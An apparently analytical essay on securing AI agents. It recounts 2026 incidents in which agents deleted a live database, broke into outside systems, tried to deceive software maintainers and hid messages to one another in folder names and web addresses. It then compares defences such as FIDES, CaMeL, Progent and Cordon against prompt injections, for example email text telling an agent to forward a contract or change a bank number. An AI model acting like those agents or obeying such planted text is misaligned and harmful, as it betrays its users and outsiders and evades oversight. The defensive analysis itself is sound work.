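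The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in its own tests in late July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations (AISI, 2026). *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5. According to Information Security Buzz, they included attempts to deceive software maintainers and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

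In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant wiki for German software developers. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the agents used it as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents left roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

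| Incident | Harm | What it involved | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Disclosure (demonstration) | Private company data | Outsider's text |
| Replit | Alteration | A deleted live database | Agent's own choice |
| ClawHavoc | Disclosure | Passwords and cryptocurrency wallets | Outsider's software |
| Medicare portal | Both, mostly disclosure | Non-public files, one test file added | Agent's own choice |
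| Hugging Face | Both, mostly disclosure | Internal datasets and credentials, code run on servers | Agents' own choices and messages to one another |
| Anthropic's three cases | Unauthorized access | Real systems of three organisations | Agents' own choices, on the assumption of a simulation |
| AI Security Institute | Alteration (attempted) | Malicious code for an open-source project | Agents' own choices |
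| German wiki | Alteration | About 17,000 posts | Agents' own choices |

These cases give little support to the idea that agents do harm mostly by altering data, because disclosure is at least as prominent in them. In both cases that began with an outsider, the outsider was trying to cause a leak.

The sample is not representative, however, so counting the rows would be misleading. The Medicare, Anthropic and AI Security Institute cases came to light because AI developers and testers examined their own runs. Hugging Face detected its intrusion itself, but that break-in also began in a developer's test. Some of these runs had reduced safeguards. Break-ins are also more likely to make the news than wrong figures in a spreadsheet. If agents often make small mistakes in business records, the kind of error that worried Clark and Wilson, few of those mistakes would appear in a list like this one.

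METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a larger collection with similar limits, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR, which evaluates AI models, took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, mostly published by Anthropic. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR acknowledges that it could have missed much more severe cases that companies did not report or did not catch. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. Of the two, deception is closer to Clark and Wilson's concerns, because a user who believes a false report has a record that no longer matches the real world.

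### A corrupted instruction can cause a leak

Prompt injection is a failure of integrity in the sense that someone has tampered with what the agent takes to be its instructions, but it may lead to a failure of confidentiality. This happens in EchoLeak and in the main attack in Raghavan and Schneier's argument for integrity, where planted text causes agents to reveal secret keys. Three of the four examples that Qu and colleagues give for their integrity properties also end in a leak, the exception being the biased paper review.

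One could still say that integrity is the main problem because the integrity failure comes first. A defence that stopped all injections would prevent an outsider from using them to leak the firm's invoices or change the supplier's bank account number. This is a good reason to concentrate defences on the instructions.

But the same reasoning would make the military's original problem one of integrity too. Harry's text editor also leaked Tom's file because of hidden instructions, yet the Bell-LaPadula rules dealt with this by limiting where a program could send what it had read. If Raghavan and Schneier are right that prompt injection may be unsolvable in current models, that is a reason to track the secrets agents read and limit where they can send them, even though the attack begins with corrupted instructions.

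The kind of harm also affects what a victim can do afterwards. A firm can restore a deleted database if it has a backup, and it can find and reverse a change to a bank account number if it has a good log and has not yet sent the money. It cannot take back leaked information. It can replace a leaked password, but it cannot do much about a leaked medical record. Calling both injections integrity failures obscures this difference.

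### Controlling actions can prevent some leaks

An agent can disclose what it has read only by taking some further action, such as sending an email, posting a file, or showing the data to someone who should not see it. A system that controls the agent's actions can therefore prevent leaks without necessarily knowing which data are secret.

Qu and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent send email only to addresses on a trusted list. Suppose an attacker injects an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The agent may obey, but the email tool blocks the email because the address is not on the list. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the firm could keep the list as a constrained data item, let agents send email only through one certified program, and prevent them from changing the list. The firm would then be using the commercial model's mechanisms to protect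 a secret, which the granularity group at the 1987 workshop had suspected was possible.

The list of addresses does not help in Qu and colleagues' example of the debugging report, because the user asked the agent to send the report to a teammate, whose address would be on the list. The email becomes a leak only because the report now contains private settings. Stopping it requires information about the contents, from either labels or a program that checks for secrets.

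Finding every action that can disclose information is also difficult. A web search sends the search terms to whoever runs the search engine. OpenAI found that agents without permission to communicate had left messages for one another in folder names, and that other agents had put messages in web addresses. A rule that covers only email would miss these methods, which resemble the covert channels of military systems.

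Control over outgoing messages also would not have prevented all the disclosures in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases. In both, the agents broke into someone else's system, so private data was disclosed without authorization as soon as they read it. OpenAI needed to control which systems its agents could reach and what they could do there, and the Australian government and Hugging Face needed to keep the agents out of their systems.

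### Harm that leaves the owner's records intact

Suppose the firm that buys parts gives the buyer's job to an agent and asks it to find the lowest price. The agent breaks into a supplier's server, reads a private price list, and uses Order to buy at the best price. Order leaves the firm's records in a valid state and enters the purchase in the log. The parts arrive, the invoice matches and the books balance. The agent has broken none of Clark and Wilson's nine rules on the firm's system, because the break-in touched none of the firm's constrained data. Rule C4 requires only that the log show what the certified programs did, so the log may contain nothing about the break-in.

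The supplier was still harmed, so "harmful action" is a wider category than a failure of integrity in Clark and Wilson's sense. Their model protects data that an owner has placed under a policy. Of the eight incidents, the Replit deletion best fits their idea of an integrity failure, because the agent destroyed records that its own user wanted to keep. A program that could only add or amend individual entries, run under suitable permissions, would have prevented the deletion.

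The German wiki case fits the Clark-Wilson model less well. The agents altered the site, but it was communally edited, and its pages were closer to unconstrained data than to a company's accounts. The attempts to deceive software maintainers in the AI Security Institute's tests fit even less well, because a lie or a threat can harm a person without changing any data.

In some cases the agent violated the victim's own integrity policy, as in the attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project. In the case of the price list, however, the supplier's complaint is about secrecy. In either case, the rules would have to run on the victim's computers. A firm can decide which of its programs may change its accounts, but it cannot write access triples for a supplier's server. It can, however, restrict the actions of its own agent, including actions that involve none of its own data. Such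 a restriction was missing in a case described by Fortune (2026), in which OpenAI's agents collected digital keys that people had left exposed online and used them to take data from an FBI crime-statistics site.

Schneier's phrase "write access to the world" covers all of this. But Clark and Wilson could call a change improper because the owner of the accounts had first defined a valid state, such as books that balance. Nobody has defined a valid state for the world, and people disagree about much of what the definition would include. So in practice, the standard for an agent's actions towards outsiders has to come from laws, other people's permissions and what the user would have wanted. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI classed the wiki incident as "misalignment", meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions. That classification does not depend on whether the agents damaged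 a record or revealed a secret.

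## The case for tracking secrecy and trust labels in AI agents

An agent that can open a firm's files and read its incoming email can leak those files much as Harry's text editor used Dick's permissions to leak Tom's file. For example, a treasurer is allowed to open the firm's contracts, but a stranger's email can make the treasurer's agent forward them.

A careful enough inspection could have found the hidden instructions in Harry's editor before Dick ran it, but a sound agent can pick up hostile instructions halfway through a task, for example from an email. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* uses the rule of thumb that an injection or a model's mistake can make an agent do anything its user could ask it to do. The Bell-LaPadula rules came from similar pessimism about software.

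### What a permission for a tool leaves out

Suppose a firm lets an agent change the bank account numbers in its supplier records, because suppliers sometimes change banks. The agent makes a tool call that gives one supplier a new number. The change is proper if the treasurer typed the number, but it is probably fraud if the number came from a stranger's email. The tool, the supplier and the format of the number are the same either way, so a rule based only on these cannot tell the two cases apart.

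*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that Progent, which enforces written rules about tool calls, checks a call's name and arguments but does not track where the arguments came from. Secrets raise the same problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

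Labels could also catch the leak in the debugging report, which a list of trusted addresses would miss. If the private settings carried a label listing who may read them, the system could check whether the teammate was listed and block the email if not.

The firm could instead ask another model to judge each call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) objects that a model which correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests still allows the other 1%, which attackers can exploit. The paper also examines 11 real attacks on agents and attributes most of them, at least in part, to insecure flows of information. Filters and special training have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues report that one group of researchers adapted attacks to 12 such defences and beat most of them more than 90% of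 the time.

Information-flow control uses ordinary software to track labels on data and block the flows that a policy forbids. The case for using it in AI agents is that the software applies the policy the same way every time, however persuasive an email is.

### How FIDES works

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft described a system of this kind, called FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Its documentation lists FIDES as an experimental feature.

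FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be "public", "secret", or a list of the people who may read the data, such as the sender and recipients of an email.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is only as trustworthy as the worse one, and only people who may read both may read the result. If *i* is the integrity label and *R* the set of readers, then:

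(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂), where trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least upper bound, the same operation that gives a combined military document all the categories of its parts.

The agent's context is everything the model receives as input, including the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of the whole context.

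1. The user's request enters the context as trusted and public.
2. A planning model proposes a tool call, which takes on the context's label.
3. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, compares the labels with the policy for that tool and either allows the call or blocks it.
4. The tool runs and returns a result with its own labels.
5. If the result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
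6. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or it can open the variable, which adds the contents and their label to the context.

The policies in step 3 apply two tests. The trusted-action test allows a call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. The permitted-flow test allows a call to send data only if every recipient may read that data. A firm can require calls to pass both tests or either one. If either is enough, a user can still choose to share a secret, but an injected instruction cannot cause the agent to share it.

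FIDES also has a quarantined model, which is a second language model with no tools. Willison (2023) had proposed this idea two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The quarantined model can summarise a hostile email, but it can't carry out an instruction in the email to forward a file. FIDES puts the model's answer into another variable.

In some tasks, the planning model's next step depends on the content of untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to look for a meeting request in three emails and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model reads only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model puts the date and names into a second variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can reject free text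 from an untrusted source but accept a yes or no, which is a single bit and can't contain instructions.

### A contract and a hostile email

Suppose the treasurer asks an AI assistant to read a confidential contract and an email about it, then send the lawyer a summary. The email is from a stranger, who copied in the lawyer and the buyer. It contains instructions for the assistant to forward the contract to the stranger and change the supplier's bank account number.

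| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Treasurer's request | trusted | everyone |
| Contract | trusted | treasurer, lawyer |
| Email | untrusted | stranger, treasurer, lawyer, buyer |
| Combined context | untrusted | treasurer, lawyer |

If the assistant reads both documents directly, its context has the label in the last row. The table below shows what would happen to five possible calls.

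| Call | Trusted action? | Permitted flow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a summary to the lawyer | no | yes | allowed if either test is enough, blocked if the firm requires both |
| Send a summary to the buyer | no | no | blocked |
| Send the contract to the stranger | no | no | blocked |
| Change the bank account number | no | not relevant | blocked |
| Look at the treasurer's calendar | not required | not relevant | allowed |

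The system blocks both of the stranger's instructions without identifying the email as an attack. It would also block the change to the bank account number if the treasurer had asked for it, because it cannot determine who requested the call.

FIDES can avoid this by hiding the email in a variable. The context then stays trusted, and the planning model never reads the stranger's instructions. It can ask the quarantined model to summarise the email and then send the summary to the lawyer without reading it. For this to work, the policy has to let the text of a message come from an untrusted source, but not the choice of recipient. If the treasurer then asks for a change to the supplier's record, the assistant can make it because the context is still trusted. The stranger can still spoil the summary, because the quarantined model has read the email and might write something false.

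### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in March 2025, two months before FIDES. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection until then. Like FIDES, CaMeL uses labels and a quarantined model, but its planning model works out the whole task in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the steps.

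1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from a piece of text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
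5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the arguments and their tags and either allows or denies the call.

In the contract example, the program would read both documents, have the quarantined model summarise them and send the summary to the lawyer. The planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the email, so the stranger cannot add a line to it and can only affect the values it handles. If the treasurer had asked the assistant to send its summary to whatever address the email gave, the stranger could supply their own. The policy would then deny the call, because the stranger is not allowed to read the contract.

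CaMeL's design makes it less flexible. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, while a FIDES agent can open a variable and change course if it accepts the restrictions that follow. CaMeL's planning model must also write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so developers have to document the format of every output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats this as a modest, one-time job.

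CaMeL's policies can be more specific than a comparison of labels. For example, a firm could require that a new bank account number come from a signed contract. But as *SPA* (2026) points out, security then depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly, rather than on one rule for the whole system.

### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated settings. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and planted instructions that named the tools to use. They ran everything five times, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

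An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. FIDES with its policy checks carried out none, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three. The researchers examined such cases by hand and found that the policy had permitted the action, that the system had blocked the attack, or that only some text had changed. Without the policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the planning model from reading a variable's contents and following the instructions in them.

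The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. The result of zero therefore shows only that the checks work when the labels are right, and a firm would have to work out the labels for itself.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Average |
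|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 84 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 50 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap grew to 16 points. But a firm deciding whether to install FIDES would compare it with an agent that has no checks, and by that standard the GPT-4o version lost 34 points. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names and opening data it did not need. Much of it was intentional, because many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

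CaMeL seems to have reduced task completion less than FIDES did. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. It needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the undefended agent. These figures come from tests with o3, a later model than GPT-4o, so they do not show that CaMeL's design is better than FIDES's.

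Results on harder tests have been weaker. On new cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. FIDES also had problems with agents that operate a computer directly. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), its planning model could not receive even a true-or-false answer about whether a step had worked, so the researchers had to reveal those answers and limit how often the model could request them.

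Most of these tests use attacks written before the defence existed, and the filters earned their early reputation on the same kind of test. An adaptive attack by Narisetty and colleagues failed against Progent, but they used only one type of attack and a small model. They did not test FIDES or CaMeL.

### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the undefended agent can send money and messages without asking anyone, whereas many real products make the user approve each consequential action. With labels, the agent needs approval only for calls that fail the policy check.

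They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% and FIDES finished 50.1%. A new version called Prudentia, which gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, finished 59.1%. The ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19.

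This is a good argument if the firm would otherwise insist on approvals, as it probably would for payments. But a user who would otherwise let the agent act freely will notice only the lost tasks. The figures also assume that people read each request properly, which becomes a more reasonable assumption as they get fewer requests.

### Biba's problem returns

Narisetty and colleagues interpret these systems through Biba's integrity model. Reading untrusted data lowers an agent's integrity level, as in his low-water mark policy.

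Applied strictly, the policy means that an agent which has read one web page cannot pay a bill or change a record for the rest of the task, even if the page was a weather forecast. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that more reading never helps. If *t* is the level of trust and *R* the set of readers, then after *n* readings the context has:

*t* = min(*t*₀, *t*₁, …, *tₙ*) and *R* = *R*₀ ∩ *R*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*

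When an agent's trust label is the lowest label of anything it has read, and its output may go only to people cleared to see all of that material, reading more can never raise the label or add to the people allowed to see the output. Military systems with floating labels failed for much the same reason.

Clark and Wilson made much the same complaint about Biba in 1987, since businesses enter new data all day. The complaint is at least as strong for agents, because people want an agent that can read an invoice and pay it, or read a bug report and fix the bug. The ordinary agent's fall from 84% to 42% under label checks is a rough indication of how much work depends on acting on what the agent reads.

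### Controlled upgrades and rule C5

Current systems use controlled upgrades, which let untrusted data count as trusted under certain conditions. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are one example. Prudentia adds endorsement, which lets the user declare an item trustworthy. If an email contains ten to-do items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

APPA, a system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, lets an agent create a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted text. The copy can return only a form with fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity chosen from a list, and APPA then discards the copy. APPA can also ask a person or a program to authorize a single call, which leaves all labels unchanged.

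In tests with three 2026 models, APPA completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On simulated office tasks, one model's completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% when the temporary copies were removed. Two versions of FIDES did much worse on the same tasks, but this is weak evidence against FIDES because the researchers had not given them policies that covered the benchmark's rules.

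Clark and Wilson's own answer was rule C5, which requires a certified program to make either a valid change or no change, whatever input it receives. Suppose the firm has ordered and received $1,200 of parts, and a stranger emails a false invoice for $12,000. The table shows how each method would treat the invoice.

| Method | What it checks | The false invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer (FIDES) | The answer is a single bit | accepted if the email persuades the quarantined model to answer yes |
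| Fixed form (APPA) | The amount is a number within set limits | accepted if the limits include $12,000 |
| Endorsement (Prudentia) | The user trusts the email | depends on what the user notices |
| Bill, certified under C5 | The amount matches the order and the delivery | rejected |

The yes-or-no answer and the fixed form limit how much a stranger can say to the agent, which is a good way to keep out instructions. But C5 requires the resulting change to be valid, and a false number can fit within those limits. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text can still make the temporary copy choose a false value from the permitted ones, and that whoever installs the system must decide whether to trust the result.

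Endorsement can take account of meaning, because the user reads the email. But the user has to judge each item separately, whereas under C5 somebody certifies the method once and staff then use it routinely. A user who endorses an email also endorses any hostile instruction they missed in it.

C5 has limits too. Bill would accept a false invoice for exactly $1,200, and the rule does not protect secrecy. The two approaches can work together, since APPA lets a firm register its own program for turning untrusted data into trusted data. If that program compared the invoice with the order and the delivery, the upgrade would meet C5. Somebody would still have to write and certify the program, as with the filters in CW-Lite, but the labels would show where the firm needs one.

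### What a trusted label leaves out

The labels also depend on someone assigning them correctly. If the treasurer pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system treats that text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues add that the released version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so forgetting a label removes the protection. Both FIDES and CaMeL assume that tools are not malicious, an assumption that some skills in OpenClaw's library would have violated.

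An agent can leak secrets even when its labels are correct. Suppose the assistant reads the contract and books a flight only if the contract price is above a certain figure. The airline then learns something about the price, even though the assistant sent it no part of the contract. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee because preventing them would mean that, once an agent had read a secret, it could do almost nothing an outsider could notice. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system. Such leaks are related to the covert channels in military computers.

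More seriously, "trusted" means only that no stranger's text influenced the decision, and most of the prominent incidents of 2026 began with agents' own choices. A coding agent that decides to delete a database after reading only its user's files would pass the trusted-action test, because its context is trusted. Labels are therefore a strong defense against attacks like EchoLeak but a weak one against an agent's own mistakes, such as the Replit deletion. Kolluri and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover a model that misunderstands its task.

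### How military these designs are

The labels come from military computer security. The confidentiality labels follow Bell-LaPadula, and the integrity labels follow Biba. FIDES and CaMeL also follow the military approach of trusting the user and restricting the program, so neither would stop the invoice clerk from having an agent pay the company he invented.

The labels now contain lists of readers instead of clearances, and a firm can take those lists from the addresses on an email without needing a classification office. CaMeL's policies are closer to commercial practice because they can tie a particular tool to particular sources of data, much as type enforcement does.

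The controlled upgrades serve a commercial purpose by letting ordinary staff bring in outside data all day. APPA also keeps a log of completed actions, so a policy can require a recorded delivery before a payment and forbid a second payment. Clark and Wilson regretted that their rules left such sequences to each program's code. However, if a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, APPA's log will not show the payment, and the agent could pay twice unless the firm checks with the bank.

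## Whether an agent's work can be confined to well-formed transactions

In the Clark-Wilson model, a clerk who may be dishonest can still work on the accounts because the clerk can change them only through certified programs. A firm could restrict an AI agent in the same way. Unlike labels, which restrict what an agent may do after it reads something untrusted, certified programs limit what it can do to the firm's records regardless of what it has read.

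### An agent in the clerk's place

The model carries over to an agent fairly directly.

| Clark-Wilson term | Equivalent for an agent that handles refunds |
|---|---|
| User | The agent, under an identity of its own |
| Transformation procedure (TP) | A narrow tool, such as Refund |
| Constrained data item (CDI) | The shop's orders, refunds and log |
| Unconstrained data item (UDI) | Web pages, customers' messages and whatever the model writes |
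| Access triple | (refund agent, Refund, {orders, refunds, log}) |

The language model's output counts as an unconstrained data item (UDI) for the same reason as a clerk's typing. Rule C5 then requires the Refund tool to respond safely to any request the language model could make, so nobody has to predict what it will write. People certify the tool, which is ordinary software and applies the same checks every time.

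An agent's memory needs similar caution, because a claim from an untrusted source can remain there for weeks. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that gives memories from such sources no authority to trigger actions. According to the paper, this rule derives from Biba, and the procedure for raising a memory's authority derives from Clark and Wilson.

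The enforcement rules matter as much as the tools. If the agent also has a general database tool, it can change the refunds without using Refund, which violates E1. If it can edit its own permissions, that violates E4. The checks therefore have to run outside the model. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly recommends limits that nobody can override by manipulating what the agent reads.

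### A refund for a broken lamp

A customer paid $80 for a lamp, and the shop has already refunded $30. The Refund tool takes an order number and an amount *a*. It looks up the price *p* and the total already refunded *r*, and pays only if:

0 < *a* ≤ *p* − *r*

The Refund tool can pay at most $50 on this order. The customer falsely writes that a manager has approved a $500 refund, and the agent believes it and calls Refund with that amount. The tool rejects the call because $500 is over the limit, so nothing changes even though the lie went undetected.

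The customer then makes another false claim, that the lamp arrived broken, and the agent requests a $50 refund. The shop pays $50 it does not owe, although this time the transaction satisfies every rule. The agent has permission to run Refund, the amount is within the limit, the log records the payment and the books balance.

The tool protects internal consistency by preventing refunds on an order from exceeding its price, but it can't protect external consistency, because nothing in the shop's records shows whether the lamp is broken. Similarly, the storekeeper's false count of 100 parts made the Stock account differ from the actual stock.

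The guarantee is still useful because it limits the loss. If the agent can reach 1,000 orders with $50 left to refund on each, liars can take at most $50,000, and the shop can reduce this with a daily limit. To catch the false story, the shop needs evidence from someone other than the customer. Refund could require a record that the warehouse has received and inspected the lamp, and only warehouse staff could create that record. Honest customers would then wait longer for their money.

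The condition must also hold at the moment of payment. Two agents could each read that the shop has refunded $30 and each pay $50, as with two overlapping copies of Pay. Refund must therefore check the balance and record the payment in a single step.

A simpler safeguard is to refuse any payment if the order record has changed since the agent read it, but this would block a valid refund whenever the customer had updated an address. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which an agent is about to release a dataset. A routine audit note and a failed quality check both change the data's version number, but only the failed check makes the release unsafe. The refund tool should therefore recheck the balance instead of the record's version number.

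### When one tool can do almost anything

A coding agent usually has a command line, a single tool that runs whatever text the agent gives it, whether that text runs the tests, deletes a database or uploads a password file. Rule C2 requires someone to certify that a program always leaves valid data valid. A command line doesn't meet this requirement, because some commands destroy the data. The storekeeper's text editor had the same problem, so the firm kept the editor away from the accounts.

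A firm could replace a coding agent's command line with narrow tools for editing files and running tests. This would make the agent less useful, partly because it could no longer combine commands in ways nobody planned. The testing tool would also still run code that the agent may have just written.

"Valid" is also less clearly defined for software than for a ledger. Tests are the closest equivalent to checking that the books balance, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of.

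Recent systems deal with this by certifying the use of a tool or its effects instead of the tool itself. Progent checks each call, Context-to-Execution Integrity checks the exact effect of each action, and Cordon checks the combined effects of a task before making them permanent.

### Progent's rules for individual calls

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list turns out to require posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that allow those steps. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so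 Progent blocks the call.

The hostile message might also persuade the language model to propose a rule allowing email. To guard against this, Progent uses a solver, a program that can settle logical questions about the rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink automatically but cannot grow without approval.

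Progent's rules can set limits that an access triple cannot, such as a maximum refund of $50. But they compare a call's arguments only with fixed values, so the Refund tool itself must still check how much the shop has already refunded.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of injection attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the results show how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, not what the solver's guarantee achieved. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and human review of the rules reduced them to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

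*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are hard for people to write. It also warns that hostile text may cause an update to loosen the limits. The solver addresses the second objection if whoever approves the expansions rejects the bad ones.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. The false claim about the lamp is an attack of this kind. The command line is even harder to secure, because a rule can match the text of a command that runs a script but cannot determine what the script will do. Progent also worked with OpenHands, a coding agent, but the test used AgentDojo's office, travel and banking tasks, so it provides little evidence about coding.

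### Context-to-Execution Integrity and exact effects

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) focuses mainly on "authority laundering", in which text that should serve only as evidence ends up choosing an action. A coding agent can properly use a test log to find out which file failed, but text in the log should not be able to make the agent run a command on the company's live database.

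The system, CXI for short, turns each proposed action into a manifest, an exact description of the action that includes the state of the files or database it will change. Software outside the model then makes three checks.

- Field authority: every important part of the action, such as the tool, the target and the approval status, must come from a source allowed to choose it. A validated file path from the log may fill in the file name but nothing else.
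- Effect authority: if the action contains something like a code patch, CXI works out exactly which files would change and how, and a validator must accept that change.
- Invocation authority: the action needs a single-use permission to happen now, so hostile text cannot make the agent repeat it.

All three must refer to the same manifest. If anything changes after the checks, the manifest no longer matches and CXI does not run the action.

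CXI restricts the command line and never runs raw commands from untrusted text. Instead, trusted code builds each command from a limited set of intentions and runs it with restrictions on files, network access and other programs. Patches can contain new code, but the validator rejects those that touch forbidden files, disable automated checks or write secrets.

People can certify the validator by showing that it recognises the forbidden kinds of patch. They do not have to show that every possible patch is safe. It is much easier to check that a patch leaves the automated tests switched on than to check that its code is correct.

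Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding episodes.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| Model's output could not be read as an action | 73 |
| No authorization for the effect | 61 |
| Authorized action ran, but the task failed | 35 |

No unauthorized field, effect or invocation got through. This is good evidence that the gate enforced its policies, but not that the policies were right, because the policies define what counts as unauthorized. The 35 failures also show that an authorized change can be a bad one. CXI blocked all 20 attacks in a separate set, while designs that left out some of the checks blocked between 8 and 12.

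The policies took considerable work. They covered 24 types of action with 149 fields in total, and their validators needed 141 tests. An initial audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious. For example, some content that could change a system's behaviour lacked the necessary classification. A firm writing its first policies would probably make at least as many mistakes.

### How Cordon stages a task

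Both of these systems decide on one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a service failure. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable, but the message may contain the key.

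Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction and delays its lasting effects.

1. Prepare. The agent's changes to files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other external actions go into an outbox. Cordon records which earlier results each change or message depends on.
2. Validate. Ordinary software examines the changes, messages and dependencies together. It compares them with the user's current intent, the authority the agent has and the system's policy.
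3. Commit or abort. If the transaction passes, Cordon makes the file changes real and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the messages.

Let *T* be the transaction, *C* the constraints in step 2, *E* the external effects, and *W* and *D* the files written and deleted. The rule for committing is:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

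Cordon may commit a transaction only if the transaction is valid, its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its changes to files. A valid transaction is one that satisfies nine invariants.

| Invariant | Requirement |
|---|---|
| I1 | Secrets, and anything derived from them, do not reach unauthorized outside destinations. |
| I2 | Untrusted input cannot justify a sensitive local change unless validation permits it. |
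| I3 | External effects stay in the outbox until validation succeeds and the transaction commits. |
| I4 | An abort, denial, timeout or rollback restores everything reversible. |
| I5 | Every operation with a side effect is part of the transaction before commit, or Cordon records a violation. |
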